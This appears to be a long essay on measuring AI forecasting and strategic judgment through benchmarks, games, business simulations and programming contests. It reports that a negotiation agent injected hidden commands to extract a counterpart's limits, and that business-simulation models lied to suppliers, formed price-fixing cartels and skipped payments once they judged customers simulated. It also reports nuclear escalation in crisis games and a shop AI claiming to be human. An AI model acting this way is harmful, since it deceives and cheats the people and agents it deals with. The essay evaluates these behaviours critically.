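Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 20% if it is strong. The chance of a recession the following year is 60% after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecast of a recession is then 52% if the opposition wins and 28% if it loses. These forecasts differ only because a weak economy makes both an opposition win and a recession more likely, but a voter might wrongly conclude from them that the opposition causes recessions.

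The voter needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen if only the winner changed. Separate conditional forecasts for a weak and a strong economy can approximate this. In the example, the difference between the parties then disappears. Alexander suggests that AI could do this for many factors, since ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters. The method works only if the list includes every important common cause, and nobody can check the answer against what would have happened if the other party had won.

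*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasting with Freeciv, an open-source computer strategy game in which civilisations develop technology, trade and go to war. The computer plays a game to turn 60, saves it and writes a report on the state of the world. A model reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. The later turns are not on the internet, so the model can't look them up. The first version had 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 game worlds.

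To score a model's causal forecast, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as whether two civilisations are at war, and play on from both versions many times. The causal effect is the difference between how often an outcome occurs in each version. They can then compare the forecast with this difference, which is impossible for a real election or merger.

Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, so a good score there would not show that a model can give sound policy advice. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, warns against drawing that conclusion. Alexander hopes only that the drop in models' accuracy between ordinary and causal questions in Freeciv will be similar in other settings. Nobody has yet shown that it is.

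### Rare events and sudden changes

The Brier score is a poor test of forecasts about unlikely but very damaging events, which matter to many important decisions. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a year. A forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, and an insurer who relied on the forecast might soon go bankrupt. But by the formula above, the error adds only (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008, to the expected Brier score. The gap between superforecasters and the public in 2024 was about 300 times larger. The head-to-head score is more sensitive to such errors. If the disaster happened, this forecaster would lose 230 points to someone who had said 1%. But organisers would need hundreds of such questions to see more than a few disasters.

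Yes-or-no questions also don't show how far off a forecast was. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models in the Freeciv test for a range of possible values as well as yes-or-no probabilities. They scored the ranges with a rule that applies the Brier score at every possible threshold, so a forecast that is far off scores worse than one that is slightly off. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks made better range forecasts for the nearest dates (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse ones for the furthest dates (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). These models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

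The more capable models were better at recognising accelerating growth and extended it further. When the growth stopped, the top of their forecast range was much too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics, but it reversed when they replaced accelerating growth with linear growth. The original pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation, and 1,339 measles seasons in US states and territories.

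A lack of reasoning does not seem to explain the problem, since in Freeciv the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned at their default settings (−0.56). Missing context explains part of it. The other tests mostly gave the models unlabelled numbers, and telling them the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series put the more capable models ahead again. Adding context made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices in 1980s Brazil, but it followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. The models' knowledge of hyperinflation did not reliably change their forecasts, a failure that a leaderboard of yes-or-no questions would not reveal.

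### Forecasting AI progress

Forecasts of AI have tended to err in the opposite direction, by expecting too little growth. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November.

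About one in twenty such events should happen even when the forecaster is good, so this miss alone means little. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor judgment. They are not independent, though, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the example of a specialist who predicted in mid-January what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low.

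Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think forecasters have particular trouble with AI. If forecasters do, the problem would be slow to show up in ForecastBench and Metaculus scores, which average over questions on many subjects. A system could match the superforecasters on elections, share prices and the weather while making the same mistakes they make about AI.

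## Strategy and negotiation games as stand-ins for strategic judgment

Unlike a forecaster, who only has to say what will happen, a strategist has to choose an action and then respond to what opponents do. Strategy games test this directly. They have a winner, so evaluators don't need a panel of experts to decide who chose well, and an AI model can play hundreds of them. Organisers can also replay a saved position with a different choice, as with Freeciv.

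Replay can also remove much of the luck. In two-player poker, organisers can deal the same cards twice and swap the players' seats for the second deal, so each player gets the good hands once. People would remember the first deal, but a model can start the second with no memory of it.

### From results to ratings

The Elo system, devised for chess, turns wins and losses into a rating for each player. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score in a game between them is

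E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −½, the power of ten is about 0.316, and A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives 91%.

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. With K = 32, for example, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle near values that predict the results.

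Confirming a small lead takes many games. By the NIST formula used earlier for yes-or-no decisions, detecting a 200-point lead takes about 27 games, and detecting a 35-point lead, which predicts a score of 55%, takes about 780.

### When ratings mislead

Elo treats strength as a single number. If A wins three games for every one it loses to B, and B does the same against C, the formula predicts that A will win nine for every one it loses to C. This prediction can be wrong if C has a style that troubles A. Such results are called intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third.

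Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating, and the formula predicts that each player will win 50% of the time in matchups that split 75 to 25.

Now suppose a developer enters an exact copy of B. A usually beats both copies, so its average score rises from 50% to 58%, while C's falls to 42%. The ratings that best fit these results put A 88 points above C, which predicts that A will win 62% of their games, even though C still wins 75% of them. The ratings changed only because the pool of opponents did. Leaderboards of AI models can be distorted in the same way because developers release many closely related versions.

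A rating also means little outside its own pool of players. Adding 100 points to every player's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 among weak models can't be compared with 1,500 among strong ones.

### Games that depend on other players' beliefs

Kaggle Game Arena, a Google project that began with chess, added poker and Werewolf in early 2026. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as a party game in which the villagers, who are the majority, try to identify a few werewolves, who know one another's identities. Players argue and vote, so a model has to judge who is lying and persuade others that it is right. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, poker adds risk management.

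In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in a Werewolf contest that Google helps to run. Google says the models noticed when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims. Because Google also developed both models, an outside replication would be useful. A team game also makes individual skill harder to measure, because a good villager can lose through a teammate's mistake.

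Diplomacy is closer to real strategy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but no promise is binding. Meta's 2022 agent CICERO combined a planning system with a language model, and in 40 online games it scored more than twice the average of the human players. It was built specifically for Diplomacy, and it served as a baseline for later specialised agents such as *Richelieu* (2024).

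*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general-purpose models instead. The tested model always plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, so that differences in opponents don't affect scores. Each model plays 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models did better on average, but this setup measures how well they exploit one fairly weak opponent. Error rates were high, at 6% to 14%, so a score partly reflects how reliably a model can operate the game.

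OpenAI's o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without negotiation (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points in games with it (p = 0.79). The p-values imply such wide margins of error that chance could easily explain the change in o3's lead. Kimi-K2 may have made up for weaker tactics with better diplomacy, but twenty games are too few to separate the two skills.

### A tournament of negotiators

Negotiation games are short, so researchers can run far more of them. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared only the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Trial runs had suggested that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent would usually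 produce a consistent winner.

The agent that won the most value for itself slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. It then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. But it ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on its counterparts' ratings of the experience.

Vaccaro and colleagues also counted those ratings and the total value created for both sides, so a different agent came first overall. That agent had instructions to analyse both sides' interests before negotiating and to keep its analysis hidden. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. The designers of a negotiation game have to decide how much weight to give profit relative to goodwill, even though the game has a clear result. In a real business, the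 right weight depends on whether the two sides will meet again.

Some findings matched research on human negotiators. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from them. When dominant agents reached a deal, they took more for themselves but created less value overall.

The team also began testing the agents against people. Human and AI counterparts' ratings of how a negotiation had felt had a correlation of 0.54, which suggests that some social effects carry over to people. But 259 people had completed only 1,550 negotiations, far short of the 100 per agent that the team thought necessary for a reliable ranking. The tournament therefore can't show whether the agents that did best against other AI agents would also do best against people, on whom the trick with hidden commands presumably would not work.

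### Nuclear crises on a ladder

Some strategic decisions are too dangerous to test outside a game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers competing for territory. The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose what to do. Both sides moved at once, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

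Besides the winner, this design records how well each model predicts its opponent's actions and whether its own actions match what it announced. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than announced 70% of the time.

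The models' results against one another depended on whether the scenario had a deadline:

| Pairing | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude–Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude–GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini–GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |

A single rating per model doesn't fit the results in the last column well. Claude's record against Gemini implies a lead of about 280 Elo points, but GPT-5.2 had an even record against both, which implies that Claude and Gemini are equal. Each pair played only six games, so the mismatch could be chance.

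GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Payne thinks its training made it reluctant to escalate until the alternative was certain defeat. The difference in wins falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 by an exact test), and since each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, other features of the scenarios may have affected the results. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is stronger evidence for an effect of deadlines. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 without a deadline, within the range of nuclear threats, and 900 with one, above the level for threatening all-out nuclear war.

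At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models were trying to win a simulation in which nobody would actually die, and some of their prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Under those conditions, escalation may be good play even though it would be terrible judgment in a real crisis. Payne accepts that the fictional states and victory conditions are artificial, and considers the games useful for finding where models' reasoning differs from people's. Finding those differences would require human players in the same simulation, which this study did not have.

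### A simulated year in business

A business simulation is closer to a manager's ordinary work than a contest is. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. It must find suppliers, negotiate prices, order stock and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. According to slides published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests listed.

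GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The two Claude models are too close to rank, given their margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over them is more convincing.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the test, compares the models with a "skilled-human" level of about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra earned a quarter of that. The level is a calculation by Andon Labs, not a person's score, and it assumes that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days. By that estimate the models have plenty of room to improve, but a person who played for a simulated year might also fall well short of it.

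It is also hard to tell from the final balance why a run succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, points out. The transcripts in the original *Vending-Bench* (2025) are more informative. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the designers had built in. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then protested that it was still being charged fees. Consistently poor pricing, a different weakness, could just as well lead to a low balance.

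Models can rank differently when they compete with each other. Opus 4.7 finished ahead of GPT-5.5 when each ran a vending machine alone. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished ahead in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete for customers. The report relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in the result.

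Some models succeed in the Arena through tactics that a real company should avoid. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a July 2026 game in which all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell for no less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 to take their customers. This worked in the game, but the agreement itself would be illegal in the United States and many other countries.

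Good conduct can lower a model's score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and made less money. But bad conduct does not reliably raise the score. Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

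Fable 5 also knew that it was in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered it anyway, calling it market stabilisation. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the company tried to make it. Its lies and refusals are not a reliable guide to how it would treat real customers.

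### The same job in a real shop

Project Vend allows a rough comparison with the real world. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the company's chat system. The customers and products were real, but Andon Labs secretly acted as the wholesaler.

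The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It agreed that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of its customers were staff and announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

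Some of the real shop's failures resembled earlier ones in the simulation. For a day or so, Sonnet 3.7 insisted that it was a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer, and it invented a meeting with Anthropic's security team. In some simulated runs, a model had similarly lost track of its situation and begun acting on things it had imagined. But another of the shop's main problems, giving in to customers who pleaded for discounts, couldn't arise in the original simulation because a program generated the purchases. Andon Labs later used what it learned from real machines to design Vending-Bench 2, which includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds.

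Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, run with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss, and it expanded to New York and London. Models were improving on Vending-Bench over the same period, which is consistent with the game measuring something useful. However, Anthropic changed much more than the model, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment. It added software for tracking customers, showed the model what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic thinks this last change was among the most effective. Its staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

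The AI running the shop remained easy to manipulate. Staff nearly got it to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the AI agent that acted as its chief executive. The model then declared a member of staff to be the real chief executive. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse. It started with $1,000 and, Futurism reports, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before it went broke. These customers were unusually hostile, and many were competing to fool the AI, so their success overstates the danger from ordinary shoppers. It is better evidence of what would happen if someone stood to gain from cheating an AI manager.

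By September 2026, Andon Labs also had an AI running a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a local news report of no customers, nothing useful for sale and mounting losses. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* more favorably compares it to an ordinary small gift shop whose selection felt slightly off. This is only one shop, and a new shop may lose money under any manager. But choosing goods that passers-by want is a large part of retail judgment, and it is hard to simulate because the designers have to decide in advance what the simulated customers will buy.

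### How far skill at games carries over

Games exercise some of the abilities that strategy needs. A model that bluffs in a crisis simulation or negotiates a better price from a supplier has deceived or bargained, even if the setting is artificial. Success in a game is good evidence that a model *can* plan a betrayal over several moves. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere, particularly when the model can detect that nothing is at stake in the game.

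Business strategy also includes choices that game designers make for the player, such as which moves are allowed, how long the game lasts and what counts as winning. A chief executive may have to think of an option nobody has listed, or decide whether to accept lower profits this year for a stronger position in ten years. A model that maximises its balance on the last day of a simulated year has no incentive to keep customers beyond that day. Designers could reduce this problem by choosing the final day at random, but they would still be setting the business's goal.

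The other large difference is that most of the models above played against other language models, which may share their habits and can fall for tricks that a person would not. The early shop failed when people found weaknesses that simulated customers had missed.

For these reasons, a poor result in a simple game seems more informative than a good one. A model that loses track of a single simulated vending machine is unlikely to manage a real company well with the same tools, although better tools may fix the problem, as they seem to have done in Anthropic's office. Making $15,000 in the simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation is easier than the real job.

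The direct way to measure transfer would be to rank several models in a game, give each the same tools in the real setting, and check whether the ranking holds. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a setup close to what this test needs, with seven real vending machines, more than 500 users and six different language models. Rotating the models among the machines would keep a busy location from inflating one model's results. But the whole network had taken only a little over $14,000 in sales, so one large order could decide which model appeared to be the best manager.

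## Live contests against human experts

In most of those games, language models played against other language models. In a live contest, an AI system and human experts work on the same problem at the same time, with the same deadline and a public final ranking. The organisers write new problems, so nobody can have memorised the answers. The experts also have good reasons to try hard. For the 2026 World Tour Finals in heuristic programming, the Japanese contest company AtCoder offered the winner 1,000,000 yen, plus another 600,000 yen for also beating OpenAI's entry (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026).

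### Contests with a right answer

Each problem has a right answer in a mathematics olympiad and in most programming contests, including the algorithm division of AtCoder's finals. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved the third or fifth problem.

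A score of 8,300 is also the maximum, so it can't show the limit of the system's ability. The time the system took gives a rough indication of that limit. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system usually solved every problem from earlier contests in under an hour. This time it took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and longer to solve the fifth.

Optimization contests, by contrast, can still measure improvement after AI systems have passed the best humans. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes problems such as routing and scheduling, for which finding the true optimum would take far too much computing. Contestants write programs that search for good solutions, and a better program can always raise the score.

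### One optimization problem from start to finish

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours and had one problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. Between 10 and 100 robots stand on a 30 by 30 grid, and each must reach an assigned square. The contestant's program reads the positions and has two seconds to produce a plan that gets the robots there in as few commands as possible.

A simple program could move one robot at a time. Two random squares on this grid are about 20 steps apart, so 55 robots would need about 1,100 commands. But a program can also divide the robots into groups before the first move, so that one command moves a whole group one step in the same direction. It can also add walls, which stop some robots while the rest of their group moves on. A good choice of groups and walls saves many commands, but there are far too many combinations to try.

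On each test input, a program's raw score is its number of commands plus 100 for every step by which a robot misses its destination. Lower is better. AtCoder then compares it with the best raw score on that input:

points = 10⁹ × (lowest raw score of any contestant) / (this program's raw score).

If the best program needs 200 commands and another needs 250, the first gets a billion points and the second gets 800 million.

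Contestants could test ideas at any time with tools that generated practice inputs and animated their plans. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) made them wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 in ten hours. AtCoder ran each submission on 50 inputs to update a provisional ranking. After the contest, it ran everyone's last submission on 2,000 new inputs, so a program that happened to suit the first 50 had no advantage. The problem statement included a digital fingerprint of the file behind the new inputs, which would have exposed any later change to the file.

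Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, won with about 1.812 trillion points out of a possible 2 trillion. OpenAI's model came second with about 1.655 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak's program therefore earned an average of 91% of the available points per input, and the model's earned 83%. The model had led for most of the ten hours, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

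Dębiak's margin of about 9.5% depends partly on who else was competing. If another finalist had found much better plans on many inputs, both scores would have fallen, possibly by different proportions. Margins from different years are therefore not comparable.

### From 154th place to first

AtCoder also runs regular online Heuristic Contests (AHCs), which last either about four hours or one to two weeks. The Japanese company Sakana AI has entered its ALE-Agent in several of them with AtCoder's permission. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) covers the agent's first two entries, and a later company account covers its first win.

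| Contest | Length | AI entry | Place | Human entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 154th | About 1,000 |
| AHC047, May 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 21st | About 1,000 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI | 2nd | 12 |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 1st | 804 |
| World Tour Finals, 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI | 1st | 12 |

For the 2026 final, the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, and OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Rankings don't show the size of such a lead, because a system comes first whether it beats the best human narrowly or is days ahead.

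Each of these contests had only one problem, so an entrant's rank depended heavily on whether the problem suited it. ALE-Agent's rise from 154th to 21st in successive contests was probably due partly to the change of problem. After its win in December 2025, its rating across all contests placed it only 66th among active AtCoder users.

### From a rank to a rating

ALE-Agent placed 21st among about 1,000 entrants in AHC047, ahead of about 98% of them. A percentile doesn't measure how good those entrants were, so AtCoder also calculates a performance rating that takes their ratings into account.

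The calculation resembles the Elo system used for games. It looks for the rating at which a player would be expected to finish in the place that the entrant actually took. Suppose all 1,000 opponents had the same rating. Finishing behind 20 of them means losing to each with a probability of 2%, and the Elo formula gives a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 676 points.

AtCoder's formula uses different constants, and real opponents differ in strength, but the principle is the same. Finishing 21st against a stronger field would earn a higher rating.

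Ranking a model across several contests is harder, because its rank depends on how the results are combined. Imajuku and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini improve its programs for four hours on each of 40 past problems. Its overall AtCoder rating was 2104, in the top 11.8% of human users, but its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%. AtCoder designed the overall rating to encourage people to enter often and take risks, so it rewards high results and hardly penalises low ones. The model's results were more uneven than those of people with similar ratings. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people, but was slightly more likely than they were to reach 2400. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using average performance.

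### Comparing a model with an old leaderboard

Those 40 problems make up ALE-Bench, which Sakana AI built with AtCoder. For each problem, a model gets the original statement, tools and time limit, and submits one final program. The benchmark scores the program on the original hidden inputs, then converts the score to the rank it would have earned in the contest and the performance rating for that rank. Researchers can run this test on any model at any time, and the 40 problems give a steadier estimate than a single live contest.

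This comparison is less reliable than a live contest because the problems and many solutions are public. Imajuku and colleagues found no noticeable change in models' performance on contests held after their training data ended, and an AtCoder organiser who checked the 12 best programs found no signs of copying. Models can still use methods published since the contest. However, they can't watch the live ranking, which sometimes let human contestants guess from a rival's score which approach was working.

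Old leaderboards have caused more trouble in machine learning. Kaggle runs competitions, often lasting several months, in which teams train models to make predictions. *MLE-bench* turns 75 past competitions into an offline test. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), MLE-bench splits each competition's original training data into new training and test sets, then compares an agent's score with the human leaderboard. The agent and the humans have therefore made predictions on different data.

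A small difference in score can move an entry past many teams. In one competition to detect cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) calculates that a score of 0.99996 ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal. An agent could gain 150 places if the new test data were even slightly easier than the old.

*KompeteAI* (2025) checked for this by sending several agents' predictions to Kaggle for official scoring. All the comparable systems won medals more often on MLE-bench than on the real leaderboards. The check covered only the easier part of the benchmark, with one run per system, and KompeteAI is itself a competing agent. But the bias is in the expected direction, since, as *CoMind* (2025) suggests, models available to the agents may have trained on data that MLE-bench uses for testing. CoMind's developers also entered their agent in eight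 competitions that were still running, where no competitor had the answers.

An entrant in a live competition also has to choose which predictions to submit. In DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, agents often built many versions of a solution and chose one that did very well on the training data but worse on the leaderboard than an earlier version. Reporting an agent's best version would hide this mistake, because only someone who already knows the answers can tell which version is best.

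### Medals and mixed teams on Kaggle

Kaggle awards medals by rank. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, gold goes to the top ten plus 0.2% of the field and silver to the rest of the top 5%, according to *DSGym* (2026). With 6,000 teams, about 22 teams win gold and the rest of the top 300 win silver. Andrey Lukyanenko's team came 93rd of more than 6,000 in a three-month competition on the geology of oil wells, so it won silver.

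In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko explains that AI agents wrote almost all of his code, but he chose what to try next, often using another AI tool to find papers. NVIDIA (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a Kaggle contest, held in March of that year, to predict which telephone customers would leave. AI agents built 850 models under human guidance, and the winning entry combined 150 of them. These results show how well a skilled person can do with AI agents, but not how much the agents contributed to the rank, because neither contest had an entry from the same person without agents, or from the agents without guidance.

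### Computing, attempts and the choice of opponents

An AI agent can make far more attempts than a person within the same time limit. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates. To win AHC058, ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google, at a total cost of about $1,300.

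Extra attempts improve performance a great deal. On ten ALE-Bench problems, Imajuku and colleagues first ran a version of ALE-Agent that developed one program at a time. It cost about $11 per problem, and its average performance was in the top 46.7% of humans. A version that used the same underlying model but explored 30 variations at each step cost about $100 per problem and reached the top 6.8%. Much of this gain should be discounted when judging whether the model has better ideas than a human expert, but all of it is relevant to a delivery company that wants shorter routes, as long as the company knows the price.

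OpenAI's budgets are unknown, so nobody can say whether its wins were cheap or expensive. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!) says former OpenAI employee* (2025) reports that contestants in the 2025 final had identical hardware, but this presumably didn't include the processors that ran the model. Minaiev said that OpenAI's 2026 algorithm system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold for using more computing. OpenAI sponsored both finals, although the problems and the scoring were AtCoder's.

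The rules for human contestants have also changed. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) banned contestants from using AI to generate large numbers of programs automatically, because the results would depend mainly on computing power. Contestants could still ask a chatbot for ideas or code. ALE-Agent won AHC058 six months after the ban, with special permission to take part. It therefore beat people who could use some AI but could not automate their search as it did.

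By July 2026, some ordinary chatbots were testing and improving programs in a loop without being told to, which made the ban on such loops hard to apply. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) limits AI use in short contests to simple code completion and translation, starting on August 29, 2026. For long contests, the organisers plan separate human-only and AI-assisted divisions. Percentiles from before and after the change are measured against different human baselines, even if the same people enter.

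The result of a contest also depends on who enters. In 2025, the AI would have finished first if the champion, Dębiak, had not competed. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists twelve people who ranked from 2nd to 13th in the qualifying season, and Dębiak is not among them. The finalists were still an exceptionally strong group, and OpenAI's lead in 2026 was apparently so large that one more expert would probably not have changed the result.

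Human contestants also get tired. Dębiak said after the 2025 final that he had slept about ten hours in three days. The 2026 contest closed submissions overnight, which let people sleep without missing a chance to submit, but an AI could have kept working on its program unless another rule prevented it.

### A fast score and someone else's goal

AHC058 offers some evidence that AI can go beyond familiar methods. Contestants had to plan a factory with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, expected a program to choose a broad strategy first and then refine the details. ALE-Agent's program kept rebuilding large parts of the plan, so it could abandon a poor strategy partway through. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models and was stunned by the result.

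Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm, but the human runner-up also made large changes to escape poor plans. Nochide had thought the problem required experimental insight, but he found no sign of it in the agent's logs and judged that people were still better at that part of the problem. The agent succeeded by trying a very large number of promising variations.

That approach depends on fast scoring. ALE-Agent can test a program on 50 inputs in about ten seconds, and the result predicts almost exactly how well the program will do in the contest. Researchers and managers rarely get such good feedback, and models seemed to do worse without it in TasteVal. Nobody has run a heuristic contest without such feedback, so the AtCoder results don't show how much of the AI systems' lead would remain if it were removed.

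The evidence on longer projects is also limited. On the ten ALE-Bench problems, the stronger version of ALE-Agent averaged 2285 in short contests and 1474 in long ones. Sakana AI concluded that the agent struggles with two-week contests. But the agent had only four hours for every problem, while human contestants in the long contests had one to two weeks, so the gap may come from the shorter time as much as from any weakness in long-term planning. OpenAI's win in 2026 extends the live evidence to a two-day contest.

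Contest organisers also decide what counts as success. In one ALE-Bench problem, a food delivery company has 1,000 orders, and the program must choose 50 of them and find the shortest route. The company sells only food that still tastes good cold, and its driver can carry any number of dishes, so only the length of the route matters. Once a real company has simplified its problem in this way, AI systems can probably find a shorter route than almost any human expert could. The contest doesn't test whether they could decide how long customers should wait, which orders to refuse or how hard to work the driver.

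## Measuring long projects by human time and by acceptance of the result

OpenAI's system had two days in AtCoder's 2026 final, but many projects take weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress towards such projects by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI can complete. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs instead ask people to judge whether a paying client would accept an AI's finished work.

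### From human hours to a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR describes how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained problems that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can.

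The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one professional takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.

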